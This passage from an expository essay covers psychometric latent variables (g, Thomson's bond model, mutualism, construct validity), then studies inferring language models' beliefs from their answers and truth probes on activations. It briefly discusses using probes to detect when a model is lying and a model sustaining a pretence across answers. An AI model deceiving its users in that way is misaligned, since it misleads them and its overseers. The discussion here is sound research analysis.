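If r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, then r₁₂ × r₃₄ is 0.72 × 0.42, or 0.3024. The products r₁₃ × r₂₄ and r₁₄ × r₂₃ have the same value, because each product multiplies all four loadings together. Spearman checked for a general factor by calculating the differences between such products, called tetrads, and seeing whether they were close to zero, since in a real sample they are never exactly zero.

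The check needs at least four tests. Three tests give three correlations, and a psychologist can usually find three loadings that reproduce them exactly. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so a one-factor model can fail to fit them. If r₃₄ were 0.60 instead of 0.42, r₁₂ × r₃₄ would be 0.432 and one factor could not account for the correlations. This could happen if tests 3 and 4 both depended on vocabulary.

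When the model holds, g screens off the scores from one another.

### Many small causes

The pattern does not prove that the scores have a single cause. Godfrey Thomson, who argued with Spearman about this for decades, supposed that the mind contains many "bonds", which could be any simple influences on performance, such as inherited traits, pieces of knowledge or habits of thought. In his model, each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and harder or "richer" tests draw on more.

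Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, which vary independently and equally from person to person, and a score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses. Test 1 uses each bond with probability 0.81 and test 2 with probability 0.64. They then use about 8,100 and 6,400 bonds, of which they share about 0.81 × 0.64 × 10,000, or 5,184. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

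5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72

If tests 3 and 4 use each bond with probabilities 0.49 and 0.36 respectively, the other five correlations also match the table, so the tetrads are zero even though the model contains no general cause.

Thomson concluded that the laws of probability alone produce Spearman's pattern. Tredoux (2025) objects in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson also had to assume that every bond can help with every test and that each test has a fixed richness. On this view, the bonds are just general intelligence divided into parts.

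Tredoux has a point, because in Thomson's model the total of all 10,000 bonds for each person would correlate 0.9 with test 1, 0.8 with test 2, and so on. Holding the total fixed would remove the correlations between the tests, provided the tests overlap as much as expected. The total is therefore a general quantity that can fill the statistical role of g. But the model has no general cause, because the total is calculated from the bonds, as a centre of gravity is calculated from masses, and one could change it only by changing some of the bonds.

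*Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

### Abilities that help one another

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed another explanation, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. They compared the mind to a lake. Clear lakes might also have more fish and more kinds of plants, but a biologist could explain this without a general lake factor, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another.

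They borrowed their equation from population biology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is the help that it gets from ability j, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

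xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the amount the other abilities add to it. In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, the limits average 3, and every M is 0.05. If all of a person's limits are 3, each ability reaches a level x such that x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, so x is 12. Raising this person's limit for memory from 3 to 4 raises memory by about 1.14 and each of the other 15 abilities by about 0.19.

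The limits were independent of one another across 1,000 simulated people, yet the final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. Without mutual help, the correlations disappeared. When van der Maas and colleagues removed the help but made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a common cause would, the results looked much the same as with mutual help.

Describing the results of real test batteries usually takes several factors, with a general factor above them. The simulation also produced this structure when abilities in the same group strengthened one another more than they strengthened abilities in other groups.

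### Evidence that could separate the explanations

More correlations of the same kind may not show whether a common factor or mutualism is the better explanation. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that their simplest mutualism model is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. Other versions, such as one in which the abilities help each other in a circle, are not equivalent to any factor model, so a detailed pattern of correlations could sometimes favour mutualism.

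A notebook page, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, suggests a possible geometric test of Thomson's model. If g were the only influence apart from random error, people's expected scores on four tests would all lie on one line in a four-dimensional space. Under Thomson's model, they could lie anywhere in that space. But Spearman also allowed each test its own specific ability, which would move scores off the line too.

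Changing an ability would be more informative. If g is the only thing the four tests share, training a skill that only test 1 requires should improve only test 1, while anything that raises g should raise the four scores in the ratio 9:8:7:6. On Thomson's view, training some bonds should immediately improve every test that uses them. If mutualism is right, an improvement in one ability should spread to others over time. Van der Maas and colleagues would ideally want such experiments, though they think repeated measurements of the same people can also reveal causes under certain assumptions.

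Some evidence counts against Thomson. According to van der Maas and colleagues, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck noted that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. A loading of 0.9 would mean such a test uses 81% of all the bonds, which is hard to believe. They also noted that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Tests that share so many bonds should also decline together after brain damage, but the damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. This objection is weaker if the bonds include habits and pieces of knowledge, as Thomson allowed, because damage in one place need not remove a random sample of them.

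The evidence on mutualism is mixed. In the model, a person's final abilities do not depend on their initial abilities, which would help explain why Nancy Bayley found in 1949 that test scores in the first three years of life were essentially uncorrelated with scores at 18. But tests for infants may measure different abilities from tests for adults.

If abilities become correlated because they help one another, the general factor should grow stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The factor became only slightly stronger up to about the age of ten, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. The paper treats this as a failure to confirm mutualism but acknowledges important limitations. The result gives little support to Spearman's theory,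 because Thomson's model would also predict a general factor of constant strength if the tests always used the same shares of bonds.

### What the use of a latent variable presupposes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), accept that a good fit does not prove that a latent variable exists. They cite a demonstration in which people's coin tosses were treated as answers to test items and fitted a standard measurement model perfectly. A good fit also does not show whether a latent variable is continuous or categorical. A model with five continuous factors implies the same averages, variances and correlations as a model with six types of people, so these statistics cannot distinguish the "Big Five" personality factors from six personality types.

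They nevertheless argue that the ordinary use of these models makes sense only if the latent variable is a real property. Their argument depends on distinguishing the g in the equation from the score a psychologist calculates, which is a weighted sum of the test scores. In the example with four tests, even the best weighted sum correlates only about 0.94 with g. If John has a higher sum than Jane, the model still gives some probability that Jane has the higher g. On their view, a psychologist who ranks John higher on g can be wrong only if both people have real positions on it.

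An operationalist, who defines a property by the procedure that measures it, would say that g is just the weighted sum. Borsboom and colleagues reply that different tests would then measure different things by definition. A test with items a and b could not measure the same variable as one with items b and c, so it would make no sense to ask whether all three items measure one variable. It would also make no sense to compare people on one scale when a computerised test has given them different questions.

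The operationalist can do better by defining g by a whole pool of items instead of one test. John's g is then the score he would get, suitably rescaled, on an endless test of items of the same kind. This is a disposition, and the psychologist can be wrong about it, because a short test may put John ahead of Jane when a longer one would reverse their order. For the operationalist, saying that all the items measure one variable means that their correlations follow the one-factor pattern. Borsboom and colleagues also ask why an operationalist should take the weights from a latent variable model. One answer is that, if the pattern continues, these weights best predict scores on new tests from the pool. In the example, test 1 should count about five times as much as test 4.

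A constructivist regards g as a useful fiction and asks only that the model fit the observations. Borsboom and colleagues object that a model with one latent variable can fit exactly as well as a model with two correlated ones. If "true" just means "fits", they argue, assuming one model is true is the same as assuming the other is, so a psychologist could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. But a constructivist need not redefine "true", and can take the two variables as a working hypothesis to find out what their correlation would be. Borsboom and colleagues admit that they have shown realism to be the natural interpretation, not the only possible one.

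As with the questionnaires about needs at work, these replies make it reasonable to use a factor model without believing the factor is real, but they don't justify telling a school that raising pupils' general intelligence will improve all their marks.

### Differences between people and processes within them

Even if g is real, it may not be a cause inside any one person. Borsboom and colleagues think differences in a latent variable such as intelligence can cause differences between people's scores, but they deny that this shows what happens when one person answers a question. Suppose that 70% of people at John's level of intelligence answer an item correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might be certain to get it right and the rest certain to get it wrong. We can't tell which is true by giving the test once.

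They imagine Albert Einstein taking an intelligence test that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. The steps involve perception, memory and insight, but intelligence is not one of them. This alone is not a strong argument, because strength is not a step in lifting a heavy box either, yet it helps explain how someone lifts it.

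Their comparison with height is more convincing. Platform shoes would make Einstein taller, and he could then reach the same shelf as a taller man. Einstein with the shoes differs from Einstein without them in the same way that two people of different heights differ. Nobody has shown that changes in one person's intelligence match the differences between people in this way. John and his equally intelligent nephew might fail the same item for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he can't rotate a shape in his mind. Mutualism allows this too, since two people can reach the same overall level with different strengths.

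Borsboom and colleagues also describe simulations in which some people had one factor and others had two or more. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people at any one moment very well, even when most individuals had some other structure. To find an individual's structure, a psychologist has to test that person repeatedly and analyse how the scores vary together over time. Moods and levels of arousal may vary along the same dimensions within a person as between people, and thirst may too, since an experimenter can make one rat more or less thirsty. A stable trait hardly varies within a person, so repeated testing reveals little about it, and Borsboom and colleagues recommend studying how people solve the test items instead. Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, similarly concludes that g makes sense only as a relation between individuals.

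The statement "these tests measure g" can therefore make several claims, and the 1948 tests classify them differently:

| Claim | Kind of variable | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| A person's g is a stated weighted sum of the four scores | Intervening variable | Only by an error in the arithmetic, since it is a definition |
| Other tests from the same pool will fit the one-factor pattern | Intervening variable | A new test breaks the pattern |
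| People differ in one property, and these differences cause the differences in their scores | Hypothetical construct | Separate bonds or mutual help produce the same pattern |
| The same inner process, at different levels, produces each person's answers | Hypothetical construct | People reach their answers by different processes |

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out a procedure for validating tests of properties such as anxiety. An employer can judge a typing test by how well people later type, but there is no such standard for an anxiety test.

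In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. If the psychologist only wants to predict sweating, there is nothing more to explain. If the psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone may answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset by failing. X also correlates 0.45 with how tense other students think the person is, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking. Patients with anxiety score higher on X than people without a diagnosis. But X barely correlates with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

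A nomological network is the set of laws that connect a property to observations and to other properties. Some of the laws must involve observations, and the network has to be explicit enough for other people to check what follows from it. Each study tests one part of the network. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the property, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A psychologist studying anxiety may respond by dividing it into two kinds, but then has to collect new data to test the revised theory. This requirement limits how freely psychologists can add another variable whenever two measures disagree.

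The same method can change what psychologists take a factor to be. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a general factor found in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities. A psychologist might interpret it as skill with words, and be encouraged when people with low scores have trouble expressing their ideas. But then a block-arranging test with mimed instructions also loads highly on the factor. The psychologist was wrong about what the first four tests had in common, even though the correlations among them were accurate.

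Cronbach and Meehl allow psychologists to use factors as a convenient way of describing behaviour, but say that anyone who calls them "real dimensions" takes on a heavy burden of proof. They recommend some evidence beyond correlations, including experiments that change the supposed property and observations of how people do a test. One such study found that a navy aptitude test drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Such studies can help with the question Borsboom and colleagues raised about individuals.

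Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, notes that a network can give a term surplus meaning without the term referring to anything real. He also thinks psychology rarely has a proper network, only "nomological sketchwork" vague enough to fit many interpretations. He is right that a place in a network is not evidence of existence. Cronbach and Meehl can answer that successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are evidence of existence, though only to the extent that rival theories predict something else. The vagueness is harder to answer, because the theory of anxiety implies that X should correlate with sweating but not how strongly, so correlations of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 would all support it. Spearman's model is more specific, since it requires certain products of correlations to be equal.

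### Constructs as composites

*Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) proposes that psychological constructs have several parts, overlap, form hierarchies and vary in content. It suggests that psychologists are wrong to expect each construct to be a single, uniform thing. On this view, any one test covers only part of a construct, so two depression questionnaires that correlate only moderately may both measure depression if they cover different parts.

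This changes how a psychologist should treat test 4 in the earlier example, which has a loading of 0.6 and so shares 36% of its variance with the factor. In the one-factor model, the other 64% is unrelated to g, and a psychologist might drop the test to get a purer measure. If intelligence is a composite, dropping the test may remove a part of intelligence that the other three tests don't measure. The correlations cannot determine whether that part belongs, so the psychologist needs another reason to include it.

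The proposal fits what psychologists often find, but it also makes theories about constructs harder to refute. If measures of depression are supposed to disagree somewhat, a moderate correlation between them is no longer evidence against any of them. Someone who defends a composite should therefore state in advance what its parts are and how much disagreement would be too much.

Borsboom has since worked on another alternative, in which symptoms cause one another, much as abilities do in mutualism. Sleeplessness might cause tiredness, which might make it hard to concentrate. "Depression" then becomes a label for the group of symptoms. *Questioning Psychological Constructs* argues against this approach for giving up the broad concepts that connect findings from different studies.

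A composite can be either an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct. "Depression" is an intervening variable if it is a total calculated from a list of symptoms. If its parts are states that cause the symptoms, each part is a hypothetical construct and needs its own evidence.

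## Inferring a language model's beliefs from its answers

Psychologists fit a latent variable such as g to the scores of many people. Researchers can do something similar with a single language model by giving it many cases to judge. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this to test whether it is useful to describe such models as having beliefs. They treated a belief as a degree of confidence about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and checked whether one number per patient could predict all of a model's answers about that patient.

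### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases came from three domains. In the medical cases, a language model read a short profile of someone from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether that person had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a certain player was one. In the social science cases, it read about two conditions of an experiment, and the unknown was whether condition A had produced the higher average result.

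Each domain had 500 cases. Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions about each case to nine language models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Every question came with the full description of the case and an instruction to reason in writing before answering. For the kidney cases, the questions were of these kinds:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
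| Choice from five options | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 9 times as much as screening a healthy patient |

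The last three examples are the same problem in different words. If the probability of disease is z, the bet gains 9z − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive when z is above 0.1. The expected loss is 9z without screening and 1 − z with it, so screening is also better when z is above 0.1. The other versions have thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder's equations assign each case a number z between 0 and 1. They assume that z screens off the answers from one another, as g screens off test scores in the one-factor model. For a yes-or-no question, the probability p of a "yes" depends on z like this:

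ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + β × ln[z/(1 − z)]

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each question, and β must be positive. If α is 1.4 and β is 2, p is about 5% when z is 0.1, 50% when z is 0.33, and 80% when z is 0.5. Tripling both constants leaves the halfway point at 0.33 but makes p rise more steeply around it, to over 98% when z is 0.5. The equations also fix the scale by requiring the language model's reported probability to equal z on average.

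### Why the equations need limits

Smolin and Wilder warn that one number could encode any behaviour if the equations were flexible enough. For example, if a model answers three questions yes, no and yes, we could set z = 0.101 and give each question its own rule, which returns "yes" when a particular decimal digit of z is 1. Sixteen digits would be enough for sixteen questions. This z would fit the answers perfectly because it records them, but it would predict nothing.

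Requiring β to be positive rules out such tricks, because raising z can then only make a "yes" more likely on every question. Thirteen of the questions are yes-or-no decisions, so there are 8,192 possible patterns of answers. If a model followed an exact threshold on each of these questions, only 14 of those patterns could occur, since 13 thresholds divide the scale into 14 intervals. Real answers are partly random, so the equations allow the other patterns too, but they would fit a model badly if it often produced them.

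### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three questions about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that the language model had answered differently and calculated the fraction that the equations ranked correctly. This score, the concordance, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For capable models it was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the equations explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

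Adding a second latent number produced no detectable improvement, and neither did more flexible curves. A second number might have helped if, for instance, the model were unusually cautious about some patients whatever their chance of disease, much as rats' eating turned out to depend on thirst as well as hunger. The lack of improvement is partly because all 16 questions about a case depend on the same unknown. Questions about treatment or cost might have needed more than one number.

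For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. They also checked whether patients with the same z were more likely to have kidney disease when the model recommended screening, which would mean the model had used information that z left out. There was little sign of this in capable models.

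### Different wording and unfamiliar domains

A model seems inconsistent if it puts the probability of an event at 60% but refuses a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, since the bet is worth 0.8 points on average. Smolin and Wilder looked for inconsistencies caused by framing by estimating the value of z at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no. When the instructions imply a threshold of 10%, that value should be 0.1 for all three wordings. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest. Weaker models switched between yes and no at different values for different wordings, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet.

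Framing effects are compatible with a common variable behind a model's answers. A model that accepts bets only when z is above 0.7 is not following its instructions, but its bets still rise and fall with its other answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that even some weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. They leave open whether the reluctance to bet is irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might refuse the same bets.

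So far the equations had separate constants for each question. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the same two constants for all the decisions with a threshold, writing τ for the threshold implied by the instructions:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + β × (ln[z/(1 − z)] − ln[τ/(1 − τ)])

They fitted this equation to two of the wordings and predicted answers to the third, then fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and finally changed both wording and domain at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions were less accurate on Werewolf when z came only from the questions about probability. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than in the original test.

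This is better evidence than the original fit, because a summary of a model's answers about kidney patients would give no reason to expect the same constants to work for werewolves. But the result can be explained without a hidden quantity. Every answer followed written reasoning, so a capable model may have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold.

### Whether the model or the conversation has the belief

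The same weights can serve many conversations, each with its own text. To measure how much that text affects a model's answers, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without settling on a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variation in answers about the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them.

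They also asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually predicted other answers after the same piece better than they predicted answers after a different one. Prediction across different pieces was still usually well above chance. So there is a z for the model in general and a more accurate z for a particular conversation.

A researcher who uses z only to summarise answers can choose whichever version predicts better, but one who treats z as a state has to say where that state is. Smolin and Wilder write that models' beliefs "evolve meaningfully" during deliberation, but their measurements show only that different written reasoning leads to different answers. The difference could lie entirely in the visible text.

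### What kind of variable z is

z is an intervening variable by the 1948 tests, because the equations define it from observable answers and it is correct exactly when those answers follow the equations. The answers of capable models in these domains mostly do, so we can use z to predict their answers to similar questions and, with more risk, to new ones.

Miller's argument for a common variable also applies here, with facts about patients in place of treatments. If there is a single z, a change in a patient's profile cannot, for example, raise the reported probability but make screening less likely.

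Sober's test, which looks for a correlation while the stimulus stays the same, can provide little further evidence here. The model received each question separately, its weights did not change, and the random word choices in one answer did not affect those in another. So once the case and the question are fixed, the answers should be independent whether or not the model represents a probability internally. The correlations in the main experiment come from differences between cases. A single internal estimate of the risk could produce them, but so could 16 separate calculations that weigh the facts similarly.

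Calling z a belief adds the claim that z is about kidney disease and not about how ill the patient sounds, which might raise all 16 answers too. It also implies that the same state would guide the model in other tasks, such as writing to the patient's doctor, and that a model that says the opposite is lying. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so researchers who test for it need to know what a model believes. But if a model kept up the same pretence in all 16 answers, z would match the pretence.

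Smolin and Wilder recognise most of this. They say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and they limit their claim to single decisions about one unknown.

### Roitblat's complaint

Roitblat (2024) maintains in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* that the distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs is "mostly missing" from thinking about AI. He argues, as Skinner did about thirst, that if "reasoning" means doing well on reasoning tests, it can't explain why a model does well on them.

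Roitblat's example is an article that defines reasoning as a cognitive process and then says it is unclear whether models that do well on reasoning tasks are "actually reasoning". He thinks the article switches from treating reasoning as a hypothetical construct to treating it as an intervening variable. This seems to me a poor example, because the article separates the test scores from the process and asks whether the process occurs, which is what someone applying the distinction should do.

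*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case. It defines psychological reasoning as the processes by which someone understands and predicts thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and evaluates it in four older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3, by their answers to 13 survey statements about Amazon's product recommendations. The answers generally grouped together and predicted one another as human answers do. But Li and colleagues started each survey with a random answer to a random question, and the model could see all the earlier answers when it gave the next one. The answers may therefore have agreed because the model continued a pattern in the earlier ones. The results show that models can fill in a survey much as people do, but are little evidence of how they do it.

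Roitblat also claims that language models contain only statistical relations between words, because training teaches them to predict the next word, and that it would take extraordinary evidence to show anything deeper. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject this kind of inference. They argue that knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't tell us how it does it, and that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. They note that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans still came to track the truth about some things.

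### When good prediction is enough

For some philosophers, Smolin and Wilder's results are already evidence of belief. Interpretationism is the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder take this wording from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who applied the view to ChatGPT in 2025. Dennett, whose account of belief appeals to real patterns, and Donald Davidson are both well-known interpretationists.

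Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that attributing beliefs can help predict behaviour even when a full account of the machinery is possible. Dennett made a similar argument with his chess-playing cells. Attributing beliefs to an apple has no such use. On this view, language models should be grouped with people rather than apples if attributing beliefs to them explains what they write better than the details of their programs do.

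Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because what someone does with a belief depends on what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Its actions make sense if it wants the party and has beliefs about how to arrange one. Smolin and Wilder simplified the problem by stating the costs and payoffs in the question, so they mainly had to infer the belief.

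A small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which is a problem for this view. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (preprint 2024, journal publication 2026), call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might contain a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the changes. The experiment with repeated reasoning gives the first suggestion some support, although conversations with the same weights had a good deal in common. The framing results also suggest that the threat is smaller for capable models, at least when nobody is trying to talk them out of an answer.

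### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves as if it thinks but plainly does not. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Only a finite number of different conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team of programmers could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It then repeats the search with those two lines and the interrogator's next remark, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly to anything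 for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

Block claims only that some processes, such as looking up a stored reply, are not thinking, however good the replies are. He accepts that a thinking machine could work differently from us, since Martians might think by very different processes and it would be chauvinism to deny that they think.

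A much smaller table would pass Smolin and Wilder's tests. Each domain has 500 cases with 16 questions per case, so a consistent doctor could write down all 8,000 answers about the kidney patients, and a machine could look them up. The equations would fit these answers very well, and z would be a good measure of the doctor's opinion. Holding out some answers wouldn't reveal that the machine was using a table, because that only tests whether the equations can predict answers they were not fitted to.

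Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, and doesn't presuppose that they are intelligent or conscious. An interpretationist could therefore agree that Block's machine is not intelligent and still say that it believes what Aunt Bertha believes. This is consistent, but it makes "belief" mean much less than most people mean by it, particularly if Block is right that the machine has no thoughts. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the behaviourist differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block could ask which replies show this, since the programmers may choose any replies they like.

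A more practical answer is that nobody could build the machine. If an interrogator makes ten remarks and chooses each from only a thousand sentences, there are 10³⁰ possible conversations. A real system that copes with so many must use a more compact method than looking up replies. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others, but with further training it learned a general method and got the new sums right too. We can therefore use new questions to tell whether a system of limited size has memorised its answers or learned a method, just as we could use them to expose Roitblat's imaginary lawyer, who passed the bar exam by memorising the answers.

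This answer works for existing language models, but it gives up part of interpretationism. If good prediction matters because it is evidence that a system is not a lookup table, then the system's internals matter too, and its behaviour is only evidence about them.

### Requiring something inside

Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss both this view and interpretationism without choosing between them. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that both views require. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle, since researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

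Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, and gives the same verdict on two sentences that mean the same.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
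- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Smolin and Wilder's z has behavioural counterparts of two of these. Agreement between the three wordings is a kind of coherence, and the transfer from kidney patients to werewolves is a kind of uniformity. Accuracy has no such counterpart, because a model could be wrong about most patients and still have a z that predicts its answers. The two approaches differ most on use. A number that an outside observer calculates from the answers can't have produced them, so that standard applies only to something in the model that corresponds to z.

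Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, and that people have long attributed beliefs to one another successfully without seeing inside anyone's head. They recommend looking inside language models because they think models' behaviour, unlike people's, is too limited to reveal stable beliefs. They also doubt that bets would help, since a model can't collect its winnings. Smolin and Wilder's bets were imaginary, but the strongest models treated them as equivalent to the other decisions, so behaviour has turned out to be more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein expected.

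Researchers can also use it to decide what to look for inside a model. If something there corresponds to z, it should rise and fall with z from case to case in all three domains, and changing it should change both the reported probability and the decisions.

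## Reading a state from a model's activations

Researchers usually look for something like z inside a language model by training a probe, or small classifier, on its activations. Many have tried to detect truth this way, because a reliable reading of what a model takes to be true would show when it is lying.

### Training a probe

The researcher first chooses a property and collects labelled examples. For truth, these might be "Tripoli is a city in Libya", with the label "true", and "Rome is the name of a country", with the label "false". The researcher then gives each statement to the model and records the activations at one layer, usually those for the last word, since earlier words' activations can't reflect what comes after them. Call this list of numbers h. A linear probe combines h with a list of weights w, using the same arithmetic that gives a point's position along a direction, and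 adds a constant b:

score = w·h + b

In the toy model with three activations, that arithmetic gave 4.4. If b is −3, the score is therefore 1.4. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of about 80% that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new statements, because a probe can fit the statements it was trained on even if their labels are random. A layer with 4,000 activations gives the probe 4,000 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of 1,000 statements. If the probe does well on the new statements, researchers conventionally say that the model has learned information relevant to the property. But *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the result depends on the probe and its data as well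 as on the model.

By the 1948 tests, the score is an intervening variable. It groups recorded activations with fitted constants, and the claim that a statement scores 1.4 is true exactly when the arithmetic gives 1.4. The activations are inside the model, but they count as observable because anyone with the weights can record the same numbers. The claim that true statements about cities score above zero and false ones below is also about observable things.

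Calling the score "truth", "belief" or "deception" adds surplus meaning. If the score is the model's belief, it should work for other kinds of statement, the model should rely on it when writing, and it should be wrong when the model is mistaken. Accuracy on statements like those used in training doesn't by itself support any of these predictions.

### Control tasks

A probe may succeed by memorising. Suppose a researcher uses one to test whether activations carry information about parts of speech. Common words appear in both the training and test sentences, so the probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun without learning anything about nouns in general.

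John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 2, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 95% of the parts of speech right and 92% of the random labels, its selectivity is only 3 percentage points, and memorising could explain most of its success.

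According to *Probes and Validity*, a large gap rules out a probe that succeeds only through its own capacity or by memorising words. It does not show that the probe reads the property it is named after. A probe for truth could have high selectivity and still be reading whether people commonly believe a statement, because common belief isn't random either.

### Early lie detectors

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements about several subjects, such as animals and inventions, and tested them on a subject they had left out. A probe that had only learned facts about the training subjects would fail this test, and their probes generally passed. They described their aim as extracting a model's "internal belief".

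Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and added statements containing "not". At the last layer, the probes classified these percentages correctly:

| Test statements and training | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, after training on the six other subjects | 82.6% | 72.2% |
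| Negated statements, after the same training | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Negated statements, after training on all seven subjects and on negated statements from the other column's subject | 52.6% | 56.7% |

About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would get about 50% right. A score unaffected by the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so it would get only about 17% of the negated scientific statements right. The actual figure was 41%, which matches neither a score that tracks truth nor one unaffected by "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

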